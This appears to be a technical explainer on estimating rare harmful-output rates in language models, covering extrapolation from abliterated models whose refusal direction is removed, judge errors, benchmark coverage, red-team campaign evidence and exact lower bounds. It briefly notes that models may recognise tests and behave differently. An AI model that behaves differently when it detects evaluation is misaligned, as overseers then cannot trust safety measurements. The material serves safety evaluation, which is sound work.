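For example, if 30% of rollouts are harmful at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3% at $\alpha = 0.6$, each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, and the forecast for the tested model is 3 in a million. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If 100 rollouts at $\alpha = 0.6$ had by chance included two harmful ones instead of three, the forecast would be 0.4 in a million, and with five it would be 39 in a million. A fit to more than two points is steadier, but it still extrapolates well beyond the data.

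#### The test on Qwen 3 4B

The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The less safe variant was an *abliterated* copy, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing. The developers took the HarmBench prompts on which Qwen never complied in 100 rollouts and asked which were hidden failures, here meaning prompts that would produce at least one harmful answer in an unusually large second test of 100,000 rollouts.

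Each method's score was its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failing prompt above a randomly chosen one that never failed. Logit Path Extrapolation matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it beat importance sampling.

AUROC measures only the ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method can choose which prompts to retest than that it can estimate rates accurately. The gap between the method and importance sampling might also have been smaller with a better proposal. The comparison used the abliterated copy itself as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to bring a proposal closer to the tested model.

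The developers caution that the method needs another model in which the harm is more common, and that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. The method also needs both models' logits at every token, so an outside evaluator who sees only text can't use it.

#### A less safe model may fail differently

Another objection is that the less safe model may not produce the same kinds of harm. For example, the tested model might give a harmful direct answer once in a million rollouts and put the same content into a story once in 100,000. The less safe model might give the direct answer in half its rollouts but write the story no more often than the tested model.

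As the blend moves towards the less safe model, direct answers become common while stories stay rare. The evaluator sees only direct answers, fits a line closely to them and forecasts a rate of about 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. This is the same under-coverage that occurs when an importance-sampling proposal misses the stories, and the evaluator cannot detect it from how well the line fits.

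### What a larger budget can correct

In this example, enough rollouts from the less safe model would correct the importance sampling estimate, because some stories would appear and their large weights would raise it. But more rollouts on the same blends would only make the wrong line more precise. Blends closer to the tested model would show the rate levelling off at about 1 in 100,000, but detecting this would take about as many rollouts as naive sampling.

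In general, the expected squared error of an extrapolation is roughly

$$(\text{error of the trend})^2 + \frac{V}{n},$$

where $V/n$ is the sampling variance with $n$ rollouts. An unbiased sampling estimator has only the second term, so its error keeps shrinking as the budget grows. With an extrapolation, extra rollouts soon stop helping if the trend is wrong. Wu and Hilton saw such a plateau when they gave their activation method more samples. Kazdan and colleagues likewise note that their prediction need not approach the truth even with unlimited rollouts on every prompt, because the harm probabilities may not follow a beta distribution.

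Testing more prompts can reduce the error in the trend itself, because the top ten scores then come from further into the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum show that for some common tail shapes, the error from curvature becomes small compared with the noise as the test set grows. For others, it remains comparable to the noise however large the test set is.

An evaluator can check a trend by holding out some of the data, for example by forecasting the worst of 10,000 tested prompts from 1,000 of them. A good match shows that the trend holds over that range. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues span at most three orders of magnitude, and they suggest that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation. But their data would almost certainly not include a dangerous kind of prompt that appears once in a hundred million.

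Extrapolated rates are safer for choosing which prompts get rollouts than for replacing rollouts. If the forecasts only set each prompt's chance of a retest, and the evaluator weights each result by the inverse of that chance, as after a screen, a wrong forecast makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

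## What can make a rare-harm estimate wrong even when the sampling is sound?

A sampling method can only estimate how often the judge flags harm. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.01%, and the judge catches every harmful rollout but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million rollouts, it flags the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. Running more rollouts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

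### False flags

Let $R$ be the judge's recall, the share of harmful rollouts it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless rollouts it flags. If the true harm rate is $p$, the flagged rate is

$$F = Rp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{F-f}{R-f}.$$

The second formula is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate $R$ and $f$ from human-labelled examples.

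When harm is rare, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, an evaluator who measured $f$ as 0.09% instead of 0.1% would report twice the true harm rate, and one who measured 0.11% would report zero. Measuring $f$ to within 10% takes about 100 false flags, so people would have to read about 100,000 harmless rollouts. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their task, uses a judge that flags too much, and presents the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, alongside a lower bound that counts only violations confirmed by mechanical checks.

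Checking the flagged rollouts by hand takes much less work. The example has only 1,100, and careful readers would find that 100 of them are harmful, which gives the right rate without an estimate of $f$. To save time, they could read a random sample of the flagged rollouts and multiply the flagged rate by the share of the sample that is harmful.

The social network Pinterest has a similar problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, in which a language model labels a daily sample. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the example above the false-positive rate is nine tenths of the measured rate.

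False flags distort the estimate more when rollouts carry unequal weights. Suppose an importance-sampling proposal produces harm half the time, while the tested model does so once in 10,000 rollouts. Harmful rollouts then have weights of about 1/5,000, and harmless ones have weights of about 2. In a run of 1,000 rollouts, one harmless rollout falsely flagged as harmful adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 40% of such runs contain at least one false flag. An evaluator should therefore check the flagged rollouts with the largest weights first. When their measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues send the flagged items that most influence the estimate to experts.

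### Missed harm

Missed harms are harder to find because they are scattered among the unflagged rollouts. If the judge in the example caught only 80 of the 100 harmful rollouts, the other 20 would be among almost 999,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 50,000. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged rollouts would have an 82% chance of containing none of them. To show with 95% confidence that the judge misses no more than 20 harms per million rollouts, someone would have to read about 150,000 randomly chosen unflagged rollouts and find no harm in any of them.

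A recall of 80% makes the hand-checked rate only 20% too low, but some judges have far lower recall. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer transaction agents recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one case it flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If the recall $R$ is known, $n$ unflagged rollouts support an upper limit of about $3/(nR)$, which is five times the usual $3/n$ when $R$ is 0.2. If $R$ is unknown, it could be close to zero, so the rollouts support no useful upper limit.

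Evaluators can look for missed harms more efficiently by reading more of the unflagged rollouts that the judge rated as suspicious. As with retests after a screen, every unflagged rollout needs a known chance of selection, and evaluators must weight the results accordingly.

### How good was the AIRBench judge?

Broadwater and Broadwater validated the judge in their hidden-failure study on 200 responses, 100 from each model. One of them scored the responses without seeing the judge's labels. Their published figures imply these counts:

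| | Person: failure | Person: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 73 | 17 |
| Judge: no failure | 23 | 87 |

The judge and the person agreed on 160 responses, or 80.0%. If they had each assigned labels at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on 50.2%. *Cohen's kappa* is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, here $(80.0-50.2)/(100-50.2)$, or 0.598. The judge's precision was 81.1% and its recall 76.0%.

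These error rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. The judge flagged 45% of the validation sample, but only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's in the main study. In the sample, it flagged 16% of the responses that the person considered harmless, but its false-positive rate over the whole benchmark must be lower, because it flagged a much smaller share of all responses.

The missed failures are harder to interpret. The person found failures in 23 of the 110 unflagged responses, or 21%. If those 110 were typical of all unflagged responses, Qwen's true failure rate would be about 25% instead of the flagged 7.5%. If the sample contained unusually hard cases, the true rate could be close to 7.5%.

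The count of hidden failures is even more sensitive to false flags, because each prompt had 150 chances to receive one. If the judge wrongly flagged harmless responses at random, a rate of about 1 in 860 would be enough to produce all of Qwen's hidden failures, and 1 in 3,900 all of Gemma's. A validation set of 200 responses can't rule out rates that low. Random errors would not explain why the ranking found hidden failures more often than chance, but errors that are more common on some topics than on others might.

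When harm is rare, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge is good. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. On StrongREJECT with a safety prompt, the study's two automated judges agreed on 98.8% of responses, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.387.

### Test prompts and real use

Even if every label is correct, the results describe only the prompts in the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a model could fail on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real use. A clean test therefore puts no limit on harm in real use without some assumption about how the test prompts relate to real ones.

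One such assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than $w$ times as common in real use as in the test. The real harm rate is then at most $w$ times the test rate. With $w = 10$, an upper limit of 0.3% in the test becomes 3% in real use. If the test leaves out a kind of prompt that occurs in real use, no finite $w$ satisfies the assumption.

Kaur compared HarmBench and AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Some gap is expected because most real queries are harmless. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

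Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. More prompts of the same kind would not reveal this, because it would affect those results too.

### When a thousand trials are not a thousand

The error formulas for naive sampling assume independent trials, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates. If each family contains $g$ prompts and the results within a family have correlation $\rho$, a common approximation for the number of independent trials is

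$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}.$$

If 1,000 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample size is 526. Using that number in the rule of three raises the upper limit on the harm rate, after a run with no harmful responses, from 0.3% to 0.57%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives a limit of 0.43%.

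Reports need to state what they count as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a test with five responses to each of 328 prompts, in which four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the card does not give the number of such responses. The four prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 of them, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses.

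An adaptive attack is an extreme case of dependence. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Counting each message as a trial would make a finding of no harmful behaviour look far stronger than it is.

### How much a clean result shows

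The rule of three gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a clean run. Kaur asks how much the same run should change someone's belief. Suppose a model's harm rate is either $p_1$ or a safer $p_0$. After $n$ independent clean rollouts, the odds that the riskier rate is the true one are multiplied by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.073. Starting from even odds, that lowers its probability from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run lowers it only to 44%.

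The table shows how many clean prompts it takes to reduce the odds by a given factor when the safer rate is half the riskier one.

| Riskier rate | Odds cut by 2 | Odds cut by 10 | Odds cut by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The factor should depend on how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs to use the last column.

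A single failure can be weaker evidence than a clean run, and it can even favour the lower of two possible failure rates. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a model with the higher rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5, which is stronger evidence than a clean run. With 520 prompts, one failure and a clean run are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower rate is half that.

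#### What skilled elicitation adds

The same formula applies to a whole attack campaign if $p_1$ and $p_0$ are replaced by the chances that the campaign succeeds against a riskier and a safer model. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by $0.1/0.9$, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence in Kaur's units. If the riskier model failed on one fixed prompt in 1,000 and the safer model on one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get the same amount of evidence.

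The strength of a failed campaign as evidence that a model is safer depends on the difference between the campaign's success rates against riskier and safer models, so a high success rate alone is not enough. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against riskier models and 85% of the time against safer ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure of the campaign above. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence that the model is safer.

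Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. Measuring the first requires the red team to try the same procedure on a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers often build such models but, according to Kaur, almost never report the success rate. Measuring the second requires a model known to be acceptably safe. The exchange rate of 4,400 prompts also assumes that both methods distinguish the same two kinds of model. A model that rarely fails on ordinary prompts may still fail against a skilled attacker. A failed campaign can therefore be strong evidence about attacks while leaving the overall harm rate almost unknown.

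### Scoring an estimator when the truth is known

Researchers compare estimators on events whose true probability they can calculate, and which one does best can depend on how they score the errors. Ordinary squared error is of little use for rare events. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only $10^{-10}$. Dividing the error by the true probability before squaring puts rare and common events on the same scale, but the result is then at most 1 for any underestimate and 81 for an estimate ten times too high.

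*Log error*, $|\log_{10}(\hat p/p)|$, treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally bad. The *Itakura–Saito loss*, which Wu and Hilton used to compare their methods, penalises underestimates more:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

It is also a proper score, meaning that an evaluator who is unsure of the true rate does best by reporting the rate's expected value. Squared log error lacks this property. If the harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, an evaluator scored by squared log error does best by reporting 1 in 100,000, although the expected rate is 50 times higher.

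Both log error and the Itakura–Saito loss are infinite for an estimate of zero, which is a common result when harm is rare. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*,

$$p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. It penalises both equally at $\alpha = 1.5$ and underestimates more heavily above that. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from $\varepsilon$. Raising $\gamma$ above zero gives more weight to rarer events.

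The table compares the scores, with $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore except when the estimate is zero.

| Score | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Log error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | large but finite |
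| Shifted-Power Bregman, $\alpha = 3$ | 0.4 | 40.5 | large but finite |

Which of two estimators scores better can depend on the loss used to compare them. Suppose one estimator is ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half, while a second is always 20 times too high. The first has the lower average absolute base-10 log error (1.0 against 1.3) and the lower Shifted-Power Bregman loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ (3.0 against 5.4). The second has the lower Itakura–Saito loss (2.0 against 4.1) and the lower Shifted-Power Bregman loss at $\alpha = 3$ (0.45 against 20.5).

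Similarly, GA-AMLS, the activation-based splitting method, did worse than the overestimating method when the loss function penalized underestimates more heavily. The ranking also varied with the inputs. At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS had a loss of 15, compared with 126 for the other method, on one type of input to the one-layer model, but 273 compared with 66 on hexadecimal strings given to the two-layer model.

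Parulekar and Liu suggest $\alpha = 1.5$ for neutral comparisons of methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. For such audits they also suggest setting $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. At $\gamma = 1$, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much. This weighting puts the most weight on the events whose reference probabilities are least certain.

#### Errors across repeated runs

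An estimator can also give very different answers from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues, who developed Iterative Unalignment, use *quantile log error*, the 95th percentile of log error over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

They prefer this measure to the average squared relative error, which can depend on extreme overestimates too rare to appear in a limited number of runs. But quantile log error can be completely unaffected by such extremes. Estimates from the earlier proposal that almost never wrote a harmful story were 40% too low in 99% of runs and about 40 times too high in the rest, yet its quantile log error is only 0.22. Naive sampling with the same 1,000 rollouts has an infinite quantile log error because it usually returns zero, but its average squared relative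 error is lower, at 10 compared with 16 for the proposal.

All these scores require a trustworthy reference. Yang and colleagues could calculate one with little computation for the appearance of particular words, but no such method exists for harm that a language model has to judge.

### Exact lower bounds

If an evaluator finds a harmful answer and knows the probability that the model gives it, the prompt's harm probability must be at least that high. Different complete answers can't occur in the same rollout, so their probabilities add up:

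$$\sum_{x \in S} P(x) \le p,$$

where $S$ is any collection of harmful answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, turn this into a search. From 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, they find a direction in the model's activations associated with harm. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Choose the unfinished answer that scores highest on a combination of its probability and how closely its activations match the harmful direction.
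3. Extend it with each of the most probable next tokens, usually the top 10 or 20.
4. If the judge labels a new text harmful, add its probability to the bound and stop extending it. Otherwise, keep it for later.
5. After half the budget, use the rest to extend the best unfinished answers one most-probable token at a time.

Stopping an answer early is valid if no later text could make it harmless. A poor search gives a smaller lower bound on the harm rate, but the bound still holds. A statistical lower limit can be wrong, and it is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful answer.

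In the experiments, the bounds were valid but very loose. The table shows results at temperature 1.0 when the search considered the top 20 tokens. Each method generated about 1,000 tokens in total, and the upper limits come from ordinary sampling at 95% confidence.

| Request | Model | Exact lower bound | Sampled upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, framed as peaceful use | Phi-4 | $3.1 \times 10^{-14}$ | 28% |
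| Explosives | Llama-3.2-3B | $4.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5.2% |
| Breaking into a wireless network | Llama-3.2-3B | $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 9.2% |
| Robbing a bank | Llama-3.2-3B | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 11.9% |

The lower bounds are between 100,000 and 10 trillion times smaller than the upper limits. Part of the gap exists because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 70 sampled answers, which keeps the upper limits high. A larger sample would lower the upper limits, and a longer search could only raise the lower bounds.

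A bound this loose can't replace an estimate. Comparing bounds can also mislead, because the differences between them may come mostly from what the search happened to find. For the bank request, the bound was about 75 times higher at temperature 0.4 than at 1.0. For the wireless network, considering 20 tokens at each step instead of 10 raised the bound 54-fold.

An exact lower bound on the harm rate can show that a model is too dangerous if it exceeds the rate an evaluator will accept, but it can never show that a model is safe. The bound also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. In three of the four experiments, the judge flagged any answer that contained one of three listed terms, so it would also flag a warning that mentioned one. Nazeri and colleagues' method lists each harmful text it found with its probability, so a person can remove the false flags, and the remaining probabilities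 still add up to a valid lower bound.
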